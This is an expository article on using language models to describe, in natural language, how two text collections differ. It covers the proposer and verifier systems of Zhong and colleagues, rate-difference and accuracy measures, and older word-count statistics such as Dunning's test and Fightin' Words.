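# Describing differences between text distributions in natural language with language models

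## What it means to describe a difference between two bodies of text

Describing differences between text distributions means stating in plain sentences how one collection of texts differs from another. A distribution is the larger source that a collection samples, such as all the reviews that passengers might write of an airline. Since 2022, researchers have increasingly used language models for this task. One model reads samples from both collections and writes candidate sentences, and another checks how often each sentence is true of the texts in each collection.

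Air Canada, for example, has a low-cost subsidiary, Air Canada Rouge, and passengers review both. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran a system for describing such differences on the two sets of reviews. It reported, among other things, that the subsidiary's reviews more often fit the phrase "mentions lack of legroom". Crowdworkers then read a sample from each set and judged the phrase to fit the subsidiary's reviews about 16 percentage points more often. The finding is unsurprising, but the system produced it without anyone having to think of legroom beforehand.

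The two collections are a *corpus pair*, A and B. Here A contains the subsidiary's reviews and B contains the parent airline's. A *description* is a natural-language statement of how A differs from B; many papers call it a hypothesis. A *predicate* is a description that is true or false of a single text, such as "mentions lack of legroom", which a reader can check against one review without looking at any other. The *proposer* is the language model that reads samples and writes candidate descriptions. The *verifier*, also called a validator, ranker, discriminator or judge, is the model that checks whether a description is true of a given text or pair of texts.

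*Held-out texts* are texts that the proposer never sees and that are used only to test its descriptions. Zhong and colleagues held out half of each corpus. The separate test is needed because a proposer that has read twenty reviews may well describe a quirk of those twenty, and a few of sixty candidate sentences will fit the sample by luck.

The method's uses depend on what A and B contain. If they are two datasets for the same task, the descriptions show a distribution shift. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) compares two datasets of logical inferences. Its system produced the description "describes a picture" for one of them, correctly, since the texts in that dataset come from image captions. If A and B are the two classes of one dataset, the descriptions can expose a shortcut, meaning a surface feature that gives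 the label away. For a spam dataset, the same system's description was that spam has more hyperlinks. The researchers then gave a classifier trained on that dataset ten of their own work messages, all with links. It marked all ten as spam, but after the researchers removed the links, it marked none. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) labels a cluster of texts by comparing the texts inside it with those outside. In social science, *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) works with congressional speeches and transcripts of mathematics lessons. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* (2023) applies the method to sentences on which a language model's predictions differ from recorded brain responses. Comparing the outputs of two language models is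 called *model comparison*, or "model diffing". Jiang and colleagues used it to find that xAI's Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than nine other models.

### The rate difference and pairwise accuracy

For a predicate, the size of a difference is a subtraction. Let $a$ be the share of texts in A of which the predicate $h$ is true, and $b$ the share in B. The *rate difference* is

$$V(h) = a - b = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim A}[T(h,x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim B}[T(h,x)],$$

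where $T(h,x)$ is 1 if $h$ is true of the text $x$ and 0 if it is false. The result lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means that the predicate is equally common on both sides. The 2023 paper by Zhong and colleagues calls this quantity validity. It also lets $T$ take values between 0 and 1, because each crowdworker answered on a scale from "certainly no" to "certainly yes" and the researchers averaged three answers. Strictly, then, the 0.16 for legroom is a difference in average certainty.

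The 2022 paper (Ruiqi Zhong of Berkeley is first author of both) starts from a guessing game instead. Draw one text at random from A and one from B, hide which is which, and guess that the text which fits the description better came from A. Write $h(x_A, x_B) = 1$ if people consider $x_A$ the better fit and 0 otherwise. The *classification accuracy* is how often the guess is right:

$$\mathrm{CA}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x_A \sim A,\; x_B \sim B}\,[h(x_A, x_B)].$$

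A yes-or-no predicate often leaves the guesser stuck, since it may be true of both texts or of neither. The verifier in the 2022 system has a way of dealing with this. It answers the question twice, with the two texts in opposite orders. If $q(x_A, x_B)$ is 1 when the verifier agrees that the first text fits better than the second, the score for the pair is

$$\hat{h}(x_A, x_B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(q(x_A, x_B) - q(x_B, x_A) + 1\big),$$

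which comes to one half whenever the two answers are the same. Ties therefore count as half a success, as they would for someone who tossed a coin.

With that convention the accuracy follows directly from the rate difference. Suppose the predicate is true of 30% of the texts in A and 10% of those in B. A random pair falls into one of four cases:

| Predicate is true of | Probability | With a = 0.30, b = 0.10 | Score |
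|---|---|---|---|
| only the text from A | a(1 − b) | 0.27 | 1 |
| only the text from B | (1 − a)b | 0.07 | 0 |
| both texts | ab | 0.03 | ½ |
| neither text | (1 − a)(1 − b) | 0.63 | ½ |

The accuracy is 0.27 plus half of 0.66, or 0.60, and the rate difference is 0.20. In general,

$$\mathrm{CA} = a(1-b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[ab + (1-a)(1-b)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2}.$$

So the two measures rank any list of predicates in the same order, and a reader can convert one into the other. For example, the legroom figure of 0.16 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.58.

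An accuracy of 0.58 or 0.60 is low for a classifier, but most of the shortfall in the worked example comes from ties, because the predicate is true of neither text in 63% of pairs. The predicate is still three times as common in A as in B. A predicate true of 90% of A and 70% of B would have the same rate difference and the same accuracy, but few people would find it as telling. Readers need $a$ and $b$ themselves to distinguish the two cases.

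A third measure, common in this literature, is the *AUC*, the chance that a score ranks a random text from A above a random text from B. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For a yes-or-no predicate, the AUC equals the pairwise accuracy if ties count as one half. For graded scores, the AUC and the rate difference can diverge, because the AUC counts a correctly ordered pair in full however narrow the margin, while the rate difference depends on the size of the margin. In the 2023 paper, for example, "discusses coronavirus-related topics" (headlines of 2020 against 2019) and a description of a cluster of Wikipedia texts about pop culture both have a rate difference of about 0.21, but their AUCs are 0.65 and 0.73, respectively.

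### Unpaired corpora and paired outputs

The airline reviews are unpaired because no review of the subsidiary corresponds to a particular review of the parent, and the pairs in the guessing game are drawn at random. If A and B are instead two language models' answers to the same list of prompts, they are paired, because each answer in A has an answer in B to the same prompt.

Pairing texts by prompt rules out differences in the prompts as an explanation for differences between the corpora. If A held one model's conversations with programmers and B another model's conversations with schoolchildren, "contains code" would be a true difference between the corpora but would reveal almost nothing about the models. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, therefore give the original and modified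 models identical prompts. They also keep all answers to a prompt on the same side of the split between the texts used to propose differences and the held-out texts. Otherwise, the held-out texts could include near-copies of answers the proposer had read.

A difference in rates between two unpaired corpora rarely reveals its cause. Xu and colleagues cite an older finding that in the United States Congress, talk of national parks helps to predict a speaker's party. The difference is real, but it arises because public land is unevenly spread across the states, not because parks are an inherently partisan issue.

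With paired outputs, the verifier can compare both answers directly. In *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024), language models score each pair 1 if the first model's answer ranks higher on some quality, −1 if it ranks lower, and 0 if the two are alike or the quality does not apply. The average over all pairs, called the separability score, is the paired counterpart of the rate difference. If the scores came from a yes-or-no predicate, the two would be equal, because ties add nothing and the share of pairs where only A's answer fits, minus the share where only B's does, is $a - b$.

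Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, object that such an average mixes up two things. They separate the *frequency* $f$, which is the share of pairs with a verdict other than 0, from the *accuracy* $acc$, the share of those verdicts that point to the expected model. The average is then

$$f \cdot (2 \cdot acc - 1).$$

One description might apply to 10% of pairs and point to the right model every time, while another might apply to every pair and be right 55% of the time. Both average 0.1, although the first describes a rare but reliable trait and the second a widespread but weak one. These accuracies leave out ties. The 2022 measure counts each tie as one half, so it would give both descriptions 0.55. The objection that a single number cannot show both how common a trait is and how well it distinguishes the two sides seems right,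 and it also applies to the comparison of 30% against 10% with 90% against 70%.

### Absolute and comparative descriptions

A description such as "is about sport" is absolute, so a reader can check it on one text, whereas "is more formal" is comparative and is true or false only relative to a second text. The definition in the 2022 paper covers comparatives directly, since $h(x_A, x_B)$ always concerns two texts; one of its examples is "is longer in sentence length". The qualities in *VibeCheck* are also comparative, and Dunlap and colleagues write them as axes, such as one that runs from formal to friendly.

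The rate difference needs absolute predicates, but proposers do not always produce them. When asked how highly rated Urban Dictionary definitions differ from the rest, the 2023 system's proposer wrote that they are "more likely to include slang or colloquial terms". This describes a collection and cannot be true of a single definition. Zhong and colleagues therefore had a language model remove the comparatives, changing this predicate to "includes slang or colloquial terms" and "sounds happier than those from Group B" to "sounds happy".

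The proposer still sometimes names one of the groups in its predicate. In a comparison of American Airlines with Delta, it wrote "mentions American Airlines' staff being unfriendly and unhelpful". Read literally, this can be true only of reviews of American Airlines, so it would show a positive rate difference even if the staff of both airlines were equally rude. To answer the question, the predicate has to leave out the airline's name.

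Rewriting comparatives as absolute predicates can also hide small shifts that run through a whole corpus, which are what one would expect between two versions of the same model. If every text in A is slightly more formal than every text in B, but no text is formal enough for a reader to call it formal, then "is formal" has a rate difference of 0, while "is more formal" has a pairwise accuracy of 1. Absolute predicates have the advantage that the verifier judges each text only once, and the result is a pair of percentages that anyone can read. Comparatives are most natural with paired outputs, where both texts respond to the same request. It is less clear what "more formal" means when comparing a two-line complaint about luggage with a page about the food, though the 2022 system did compare random pairs.

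### Search and checking

The 2022 paper names two difficulties that set this problem apart from ordinary statistical learning, "search" and "verify", and they shape every method since.

The search is for the sentence with the largest rate difference, but there are far too many sentences to try them all. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{40}$ strings of ten words, nearly all of them gibberish. Machine learning usually handles large spaces with gradient descent, which adjusts a model's numbers in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error. That does not work on sentences because they are discrete, so "mentions lack of legroom" cannot be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. *Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the obstacle this way. The ways around it are to have a language model guess good sentences from samples, or to search over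 something numerical first and then turn the result into words. Guessing is limited by how much text the language model can read at once, which in 2022 was five texts from each side.

There is also no agreed list of dimensions for comparing texts. Participants in the research for *Beyond One Output* (2026) talked about the "diversity" or "similarity" of a language model's outputs but had no shared idea of how to measure either for text. One of them had asked a model for stories about a boy and his pet. The boy was always Joe and the dog was always Fido, and the participant wondered whether the stories counted as similar even if their plots all differed. The answer depends on whether the predicate describes the characters' names or the plots.

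A computer can count the word "legroom" exactly, but deciding whether a review mentions *lack of legroom* takes judgement, because a passenger may only write that their knees touched the seat in front. A person or a model has to make that judgement for every text and every candidate description. The 2022 paper counts a description as true of a text if people would say it is, which in practice means a majority vote of crowdworkers. The 2023 system produced 3,296 descriptions across several hundred corpus pairs. The researchers had people check 21 of them, on fewer than 200 texts each, for about $1,500, or some $70 per description, and 13 of the 21 were confirmed. At that rate, checking the full set would have cost over $230,000.

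A model called the verifier therefore replaces the crowdworkers at a small fraction of the price, but it makes mistakes. For "mentions lack of legroom", it estimated a rate difference of 0.38, more than twice what the human readers found.

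## Comparing corpora by word counts, topics and classifier weights

Long before language models could describe text, researchers compared corpora by counting words, such as how often "refund" occurs in each set of reviews, and many still do. Almost every word is a little more frequent in one corpus than in the other, so the hard part is deciding which of several thousand small differences deserve attention.

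### Dunning's log-likelihood test

Suppose that "refund" occurs 60 times in 10,000 words of A and 20 times in 10,000 words of B. Dunning (1993), in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, treats each word of a text as the toss of a coin that lands on either "refund" or "some other word". There are then two possible explanations of the counts. Either one coin, with a single chance $p$ of "refund", produced both corpora, or each corpus had its own coin, with chances $p_1$ and $p_2$. If a word occurs $k$ times in $n$ words, the log-likelihood of a chance $p$ is

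$$\log L(p,k,n) = k\log p + (n-k)\log(1-p),$$

and the test statistic is twice the amount by which two separate coins fit the counts better than one:

$$-2\log\lambda = 2\big[\log L(p_1,k_1,n_1)+\log L(p_2,k_2,n_2)-\log L(p,k_1,n_1)-\log L(p,k_2,n_2)\big].$$

The best-fitting probabilities are the observed shares, which are 0.006 for A, 0.002 for B and 0.004 for the pooled text. The statistic is 21.0. If A and B shared one rate, the statistic would exceed 3.84 in 5% of samples and 21 in about one sample in 200,000.

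Dunning proposed the test to handle rare words. The usual alternatives, Pearson's chi-squared test and the z-score, assume that counts roughly follow a bell curve, which fails when the expected count is below about five. Most distinct words are that rare in a sample of ordinary size. If a word's expected count in 100 words of text is 0.01, it has about a 1% chance of appearing at least once, but the bell curve approximation gives about $3 \times 10^{-23}$, which makes a single occurrence seem far more significant than it is.

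Dunning showed the effect by searching 31,777 words of Swiss bank reports for pairs of adjacent words that occur together more often than chance would predict. The top-ranked pairs under Pearson's test were mostly ones that occurred once, such as "poultry farms" and the misspelt "sees posibilities". The log-likelihood test ranked "the swiss", "can be", "previous year" and "mineral water" highest. Of the 2,693 pairs, only 11 were common enough for Pearson's test to be valid, and all 11 contained "the". The log-likelihood test can also identify a specialist corpus's characteristic words by comparing it with a general corpus.

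The test models words as independent coin tosses, but Dunning concedes that words in real text are not independent. If one passenger writes "refund" nine times in a review, the test treats that as nine pieces of evidence. The rate difference counts texts instead of words, so it counts that review only once.

### Log-odds with an informative prior

Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, looked for words that separated Democrats from Republicans in United States Senate speeches on abortion in 1999 and 2000. When they ranked words by the difference in relative frequency between the parties, "to" dominated the Democratic list and "the" the Republican one. Ranking by ratio instead favored rare word stems, such as "bankruptci" and "Chines". Both measures fail because they ignore chance variation, which is large in absolute terms for common words and in relative terms for rare ones.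 The customary remedy is to delete function words, but that would have removed "her", which is plainly partisan in a debate about abortion.

Their own measure starts from the log-odds ratio and adds imaginary occurrences to the real ones. Let $y_w^A$ be the count of word $w$ in A and $n^A$ the total number of words in A. Let $\alpha_w$ be the number of imaginary occurrences of $w$, and $\alpha_0$ the total over all words. The difference is

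$$\hat\delta_w=\log\frac{y_w^A+\alpha_w}{n^A+\alpha_0-y_w^A-\alpha_w}-\log\frac{y_w^B+\alpha_w}{n^B+\alpha_0-y_w^B-\alpha_w},$$

with approximate variance and z-score

$$\sigma^2(\hat\delta_w)\approx\frac{1}{y_w^A+\alpha_w}+\frac{1}{y_w^B+\alpha_w},\qquad z_w=\frac{\hat\delta_w}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(\hat\delta_w)}}.$$

The imaginary counts form a Dirichlet prior, a standard way of stating beliefs about a set of proportions before seeing the data. The prior is informative because each word's share of the imaginary counts matches its frequency in some background text. Monroe and colleagues used Senate speeches on all topics as this text.

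Suppose the prior adds 1,000 words to each side, 10 of them "refund". The difference in log-odds is then $\log(70/10{,}930)-\log(30/10{,}970)$, or about 0.85. Its variance is $1/70+1/30$, or 0.048, and dividing the difference by the square root of the variance, 0.218, gives a z of about 3.9. Without the prior, the difference would have been 1.10, so the prior pulls it towards zero.

Two more invented words show why the z-score is the better ranking. Each corpus again has 10,000 words:

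| Word | Count in A | Count in B | Prior count | Difference in counts | Log-odds difference | z | Dunning's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 620 | 580 | 60 | 40 | 0.06 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| refund | 60 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 0.85 | 3.9 | 21.0 |
| voucher | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Subtraction cannot distinguish "refund" from "the", and the log-odds difference cannot distinguish it from "voucher". The z-score and Dunning's statistic both single it out.

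When words in the Senate speeches were ranked by z-score, the top Republican words included ones about babies and children, and the top Democratic words included ones about women and their right to choose. Some function words also ranked high until Monroe and colleagues added the informative prior. In the Republican top twenty, stems such as "aliv", "infant" and "brutal" then replaced "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be". However, the analyst chooses the size of the prior, and a larger one shrinks every difference further.

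### Classifier weights and topics

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell A from B and then inspect its weights. A logistic regression on word counts gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a text, and converts the sum into a probability that the text came from A. The words with the largest weights serve as the description. Naive Bayes, a simpler classifier, weights each word by the logarithm of the ratio between its rates in A and B. This is nearly the log-odds difference without the informative prior, so it has the same weakness with rare words.

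Monroe and colleagues reject classifiers for this purpose because classifiers infer party from words, whereas senators choose words because of their party, which is already known. They also point to a published classifier whose most Republican word was "meth". The causal objection has less force when the aim is only to describe a difference. The guessing game that defines pairwise accuracy is itself a classification task, and a classifier's accuracy on held-out texts shows how much the corpora differ. But the classifier's weights describe that difference poorly, because each one measures what a word adds to the prediction given all the other words. If "lost" and "luggage" nearly always occur together, the regression may divide the weight between them in almost any proportion.

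Topic models group words before comparing them. David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan published the best-known one, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), in 2003. LDA treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. Fitting the model means searching for the mixtures and probabilities that make the observed words most likely, ignoring their order. To compare two corpora, an analyst can fit one model to both, average each topic's share over the texts in A and in B, and subtract. Analysts can also use a topic model to hold the subject constant. The abortion speeches were one topic from such a model, and comparing the parties within that topic avoids mistaking a difference in what they talk about for a difference in how they talk.

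Topics come without names, so the analyst has to guess each name from the topic's most probable words. A 2009 experiment by Jonathan Chang and colleagues found that human readers may not see these words as a coherent category. In *Explaining Datasets in Words*, Zhong and colleagues give an example from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between users and ChatGPT. They applied LDA to users' opening messages, and one topic's top words were "ar prompt description detailed". They had to read the messages to see that these users wanted prompts for an image generator. The "ar" is presumably the aspect-ratio setting that some image generators accept. Their own method, which gives each cluster a natural-language predicate, produced "requesting graphic design prompts" for the same use.

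The researchers whose method this single example favours also chose it. On datasets with known categories, their method did about as well as topic models and K-means clustering, or better. So LDA can sometimes sort texts just as well, and the clear advantage of their method in the WildChat example was the name it produced. Getting that name requires a great many calls to a language model.

### What a word list leaves to the reader

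Word counting scores every word in both corpora, whereas a proposer reads only as many texts as fit into its prompts. The calculation takes seconds and gives the same list whenever it is repeated on the same texts. The rate of false alarms is also roughly predictable. If A and B came from the same source, a z-score cut-off of 1.96 would flag about 5% of words, or 250 in a vocabulary of 5,000, though the true figure may be higher because words cluster within texts. An analyst can raise the cut-off to flag fewer words.

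Monroe and colleagues also checked speeches in which senators congratulate their home states' sports teams, where they expected to find no partisan differences. They used a stricter prior that sets most differences to exactly zero. Only a few words had nonzero scores, all very small. "Football" leaned slightly Republican, and "great" and "women" leaned slightly Democratic.

The reader still has to turn the list of words into a statement. In the abortion debate, the word counts highlighted "baby" and "woman", and Monroe and colleagues concluded that one party argued from the child's point of view and the other from the woman's. Nobody could have worked out from the word alone why "bankruptci" was partisan. Charles Schumer, a Democratic senator, had proposed an amendment to stop people who protested at abortion clinics from using bankruptcy to escape their fines.

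Word counts also handle paraphrase poorly. People may use half a dozen different words to complain about legroom, and each word may fall below the cut-off. Word counts can also miss tone entirely, since a sarcastic "great service, as always" adds one to the count for "great".

An appendix to the 2023 paper by Zhong and colleagues compares their system's descriptions with the five most distinguishing words according to Naive Bayes, using artificial corpus pairs with known differences. Single words were enough when the corpora differed in vocabulary. For example, "yo" indicated rap lyrics, and "rank" and "higher" suggested a topic of changes in college rankings. They were not enough for a corpus written in the style of biblical scripture, which differed mainly in sentence structure. Naive Bayes also failed to identify the difference in topic between an English corpus and a German one, returning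 common words such as "the" and "die" (the German article).

The comparison is qualitative, and the language example is a somewhat unfair test of Naive Bayes. The researchers had added a second, more conspicuous difference to each pair and specified only to their own system which difference they wanted to find. "The" and "die" correctly identify a difference between the corpora. The scripture example is better evidence against word lists, because the classifier had the right target and single words could not express it. Zhong and colleagues describe the two approaches as complementary.

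### Token patterns in the outputs of language models

More recently, Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025) have used counting to compare what language models write. In *What's the Difference?*, they generate several hundred outputs from each of two prompts or two models and search for *token patterns*. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. A pattern is a set of tokens, and it occurs in a text if all its tokens do. Each pattern is therefore a predicate that a computer can check without error, and its rate difference follows from two counts.

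This approach, called Spotlight, was used to compare short stories by GPT-3.5-turbo and its successor GPT-4o-mini about a day in the life of a doctor named Dr. Li. The pattern {breakfast, oatmeal} occurred in 305 of 500 stories by GPT-4o-mini and in none of the 500 by GPT-3.5-turbo, a rate difference of 0.61 that few people would have thought to test for. Other patterns pointed to more serious differences. In stories by Llama 2, 73% of doctors were women if the prompt gave no name, but 99% were men if the prompt named the doctor Smith. In stories about a Kenyan farmer, GPT-4o-mini named him Juma in 310 of 500, compared with 16 for GPT-3.5-turbo.

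To choose a search method, Hedderich and colleagues planted known differences in generated texts. In one test, they changed the pronouns in stories so that half the doctors in one group were men, against 80% in the other. GPT-4o, which read both groups and listed the differences, found the change with 10 stories per group but exceeded its usage limit at 50. When each story was cut to two sentences, it found the change with up to 100 stories per group but failed at 150 and 200. A simple word-weighting formula succeeded at every size. Premise, the data-mining program the researchers chose, failed at 10 stories per group but succeeded from 50 upwards.

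In a harder test, the researchers planted informal phrases of up to ten tokens in emails to professors. Premise's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.37, and the other counting methods scored 0. Most of Premise's errors were incomplete phrases. When the researchers also accepted partial matches, its precision was 0.9 and its recall was 0.7.

These results are weak evidence about current language models, which can process far more text at once, and the researchers left language models out of the two harder tests. The planted differences also consisted entirely of tokens, which favours methods that count tokens. Hedderich and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss differences in high-level topic, information density or order.

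They also ran a user study to test whether patterns help people notice differences between texts. They recruited 50 crowdworkers and analysed the answers of 47. Each participant compared two groups of ten texts, each about 30 words long, in two settings, once with a token pattern and once without. Without a pattern, fewer than 60% noticed that the doctors' gender differed, and only 25% noticed that one farmer harvested corn and the other maize and beans. Significantly more people noticed each difference with the pattern. They also worked faster, and the average time on the farming texts fell from 301 to 207 seconds.

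People also saw differences that did not exist. The farming texts differed systematically only in their crops, but 54% of participants without a pattern and 43% of those with one reported other differences, such as the size of the farm or the use of machinery. The researchers supplied only patterns that marked the true difference, so the study tested only whether people can use a correct pattern. For the farm texts, that pattern was {maize, beans}, which nearly states the answer. The doctor texts are a fairer test, because participants had to infer a difference in gender from "her". The false reports are perhaps the more important result. About half of the readers were misled by ten short texts per side, and a small sample can mislead a proposer in a similar way.

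### Combining counts with language models

Once a verifier has labelled every text yes or no for a predicate, the older statistics for comparing word counts can be applied to the number of yes labels. Their assumption of independence is more accurate here, because separate reviews depend on each other less than neighbouring words do.

Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2024), in *What is different between these datasets?*, combine the two in this way. They compared people's answers to questions with answers that ChatGPT gave in 2022. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged each answer on five attributes that the researchers had chosen beforehand. They then had ChatGPT's answers rewritten in informal language and measured the attributes again:

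| Attribute | Human | ChatGPT | ChatGPT, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent structure | 59.4% | 99.2% | 69.9% |
| Formal language | 22.6% | 93.2% | 10.1% |
| Neutral tone | 77.5% | 99.6% | 68.9% |
| Subjective opinion | 26.9% | 0.9% | 17.5% |
| Technical references | 35.0% | 35.2% | 18.3% |

A logistic regression on the five yes-or-no answers identified the writer with 85% accuracy. Its weights are much easier to read than those of a word-count classifier because there are only five and each belongs to a phrase people understand. The same classifier's accuracy fell to 45% on the rewritten answers, which Babbar and colleagues take as a sign that the two sets had become more alike. The percentages only partly support this, because the rewriting also made ChatGPT less formal than the human writers and halved its technical references, which had matched theirs almost exactly. A new classifier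 trained on the rewritten answers might well find these new differences.

Counting can also come first, to help a reader choose which passages to read. While working on their 2023 system, Zhong and colleagues trained a neural classifier to tell A from B and highlighted the stretches of text that most influenced its decision for people writing descriptions. They dropped this approach after early trials in which GPT-3 wrote at least as many valid descriptions as they did. Hedderich and colleagues similarly suggest that future work could use a language model to explain patterns found by counting. Methods based on sparse autoencoders already work in this order, but they count thousands of learned features instead of words.

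## Proposing descriptions from samples and ranking them

The 2022 system of Zhong and colleagues uses a language model to find a difference and put it into words in one step, from the texts alone, whereas word counting finds the difference first and leaves the wording for later. The main constraint was that their proposer, GPT-3, accepted at most 2,048 tokens at a time, so they gave it five texts from each corpus. The system therefore collects many guesses, each from a different small set of texts, and a second model ranks them on a larger sample.

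### Choosing what the proposer reads

The prompt lists the ten texts and ends with an unfinished sentence, "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1", where group 1 is A. GPT-3 completes the sentence, and its completion is the description.

A typical continuation from GPT-3 would be "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical". The verifier would have to check two claims at once. The claim about group 0 also describes a whole corpus, but the verifier processes only individual texts. To prevent such outputs, Zhong and colleagues barred GPT-3 from producing words such as "group" and cut off its output at the first comma or full stop.

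The choice of texts matters because A and B usually overlap. Suppose again that a predicate is true of 30% of A and 10% of B. Only about 28% of random prompts would then contain at least two texts from A that fit the predicate and no texts from B that do. In the rest, the pattern is faint, missing or contradicted. To find clearer examples, the researchers trained a RoBERTa-Large classifier to predict which corpus a text came from, and ranked the texts by the classifier's confidence. They made prompts from the top 5% of texts, the top 20% and all of them. Ten random sets of texts from each of these three groups, with two continuations per set, gave 60 candidates.

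In the proposing stage, only the classifier uses whole corpora, which partly makes up for GPT-3 not being able to process all the text. But the texts that are easiest to classify may be those with the most obvious difference, so a proposer given only these may miss subtler ones. The unfiltered prompts presumably guard against this.

### Ranking sixty candidates

The verifier is UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters. It answers a question such as "Is it true that sentence A is more positive?" about one text from each corpus, then answers it again with the texts swapped. Two matching answers count as half a success. This keeps a bias towards "yes" from raising the scores, since a verifier that always answered "yes" would give every description 0.5, the same as guessing, instead of the perfect score it would give without the swap.

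The system averages this score over 400 random pairs and returns the five descriptions with the highest averages. Scoring 60 candidates this way takes 48,000 verifier answers for each pair of corpora. With 400 pairs, the estimate of a description's accuracy is off by about five percentage points at worst, so a one-point difference between two candidates is weak evidence that one is better. Because the system has no minimum score, it would return five descriptions even if A and B were random halves of the same corpus. Later systems address this with significance tests.

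### Training data made backwards

Neither model had been trained for its task, and no dataset paired two groups of texts with a sentence about how they differ. Asking people to read the texts and write such sentences would have been slow, because the differences are hard to spot. So Zhong and colleagues wrote the descriptions first and then had GPT-3 write texts to fit them.

The researchers started with ten descriptions of their own, showed GPT-3 five at a time and added any new ones it produced, until they had 302. These range from "contains the word 'yay' at the end of the sentence" to "supports universal healthcare". GPT-3 then wrote 15 texts for each description. For "loves school", a useful text was "My advisor is really helpful and I learned a lot." But GPT-3 might also write "I love school", which would teach the models to match words, so the researchers drew up a list of forbidden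 words for each description.

For each description, the models also needed texts that did not fit it. For a narrow description such as "talks about microwaves", almost any text written for another description would work. But a random text may well be in the past tense, so for "uses past tense" the researchers added the contrasting description "uses future tense" and used the texts that GPT-3 wrote for it.

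Three crowdworkers judged whether each text fit its description, and the majority vote decided. If fewer than five texts remained, the researchers wrote more themselves. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 to recover each description from five texts that fit it and five that did not. They also fine-tuned UnifiedQA, on 30 pairs of texts per description, to pick which text in a pair fits better.

The training exercises are cleaner than real corpora, since each description is meant to be true of every text on one side and none on the other. Picking representative texts probably also helps because it makes a real prompt more like the ones in training.

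### The benchmark of 54 tasks

To test the system, Zhong and colleagues used 54 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a text is about sport or whether it opposes feminism. In each task, A holds the texts labelled yes and B holds those labelled no. People had already written one or more descriptions of A for each task, about two on average.

The researchers compared five versions of the system. They rated all 1,350 descriptions by hand, without knowing which version had produced which, on a four-level scale:

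- same meaning as a human description, as "is related to sports" has the same meaning as "is about sports";
- close but different, such as "is about sports team";
- correlated but different in meaning, as when texts about people who need shelter tend to mention an earthquake;
- unrelated.

Each task counts once, by the best of its five descriptions:

| Version | Same meaning | Close | Correlated | Unrelated | Same or close |
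|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175B proposer, fine-tuned, with verifier | 31 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 76% |
| 13B proposer, fine-tuned, with verifier | 22 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 61% |
| 13B proposer, not fine-tuned, with verifier | 11 | 6 | 10 | 27 | 31% |
| 13B proposer, not fine-tuned, no verifier | 4 | 0 | 6 | 44 | 7% |
| Proposer limited to the training descriptions, with verifier | 5 | 5 | 21 | 23 | 19% |

Re-ranking raised the result of the untuned 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 7% to 31%, and fine-tuning the proposer raised it to 61%. The 175-billion-parameter version reached 76%. The version limited to training descriptions reached only 19%, so the fine-tuned proposers were not merely repeating those descriptions.

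The table has no result for a fine-tuned proposer without a verifier because Zhong and colleagues lacked the resources to test that combination. The gain from 7% to 31% therefore shows only how much re-ranking helps a poor proposer, and it might help a good one less. Their evidence that it helps a fine-tuned proposer is informal. That proposer still sometimes wrote an unrelated description, repeated one from its training or focused on a single text, and the verifier helped to remove these. The researchers also did not test the system without the RoBERTa classifier or the blocked words, so the contribution of each is unknown.

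Counting the best of five descriptions is also generous. An appendix to the paper reports that the best version's top-ranked description had the same meaning as a human one in only 13 tasks, against 31 when all five count. The fine-tuned 13B version did slightly better on this measure, with 14. So the large proposer often found the right description, but the verifier ranked another above it. In a separate test, the researchers gave the verifier the human descriptions and had it use them to separate the two classes. Its accuracy was well below 1, although larger and fine-tuned verifiers did better.

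Some poor descriptions remained after the ranking. For questions that ask about an entity, the best of the five was "contains a word that rhymes with 'tree'".

### What the system found in well-known datasets

Two of the six failures of the best version were probably mistakes in the benchmark. Both come from SUBJ, a dataset that several research groups had used to test whether models can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. For the subjective class, the human description was "contains subjective opinions". The raters marked the system's description, "is a review of a movie", as unrelated. For the objective class, the system wrote "is a plot summary of a film".

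Zhong and colleagues then reread the 2004 paper in which Bo Pang and Lillian Lee introduced SUBJ. Pang and Lee took their subjective sentences from film reviews on Rotten Tomatoes and their objective ones from plot summaries on IMDb, so the system's descriptions were more accurate than the label people had been using. A model can do well on SUBJ by distinguishing reviews from summaries, even if it doesn't recognise subjectivity.

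The negation shortcut in MNLI is a useful check because it was already known. MNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it. In 2018, other researchers had found that words such as "not" and "never" are more common in the contradictions, and that some models predict a contradiction whenever these words occur, regardless of the first sentence. When Zhong and colleagues compared the two classes, their system produced the descriptions "contains a negative statement" and "has a negative verb".

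The researchers attribute the discovery about hyperlinks in spam text messages mainly to the proposer, which is much larger than the verifier. The verifier could not reliably tell whether a message contained a link, which a simple rule can do. A classifier trained on that dataset had 99% accuracy on test messages from the same dataset, so ordinary testing would not have exposed the hyperlink shortcut.

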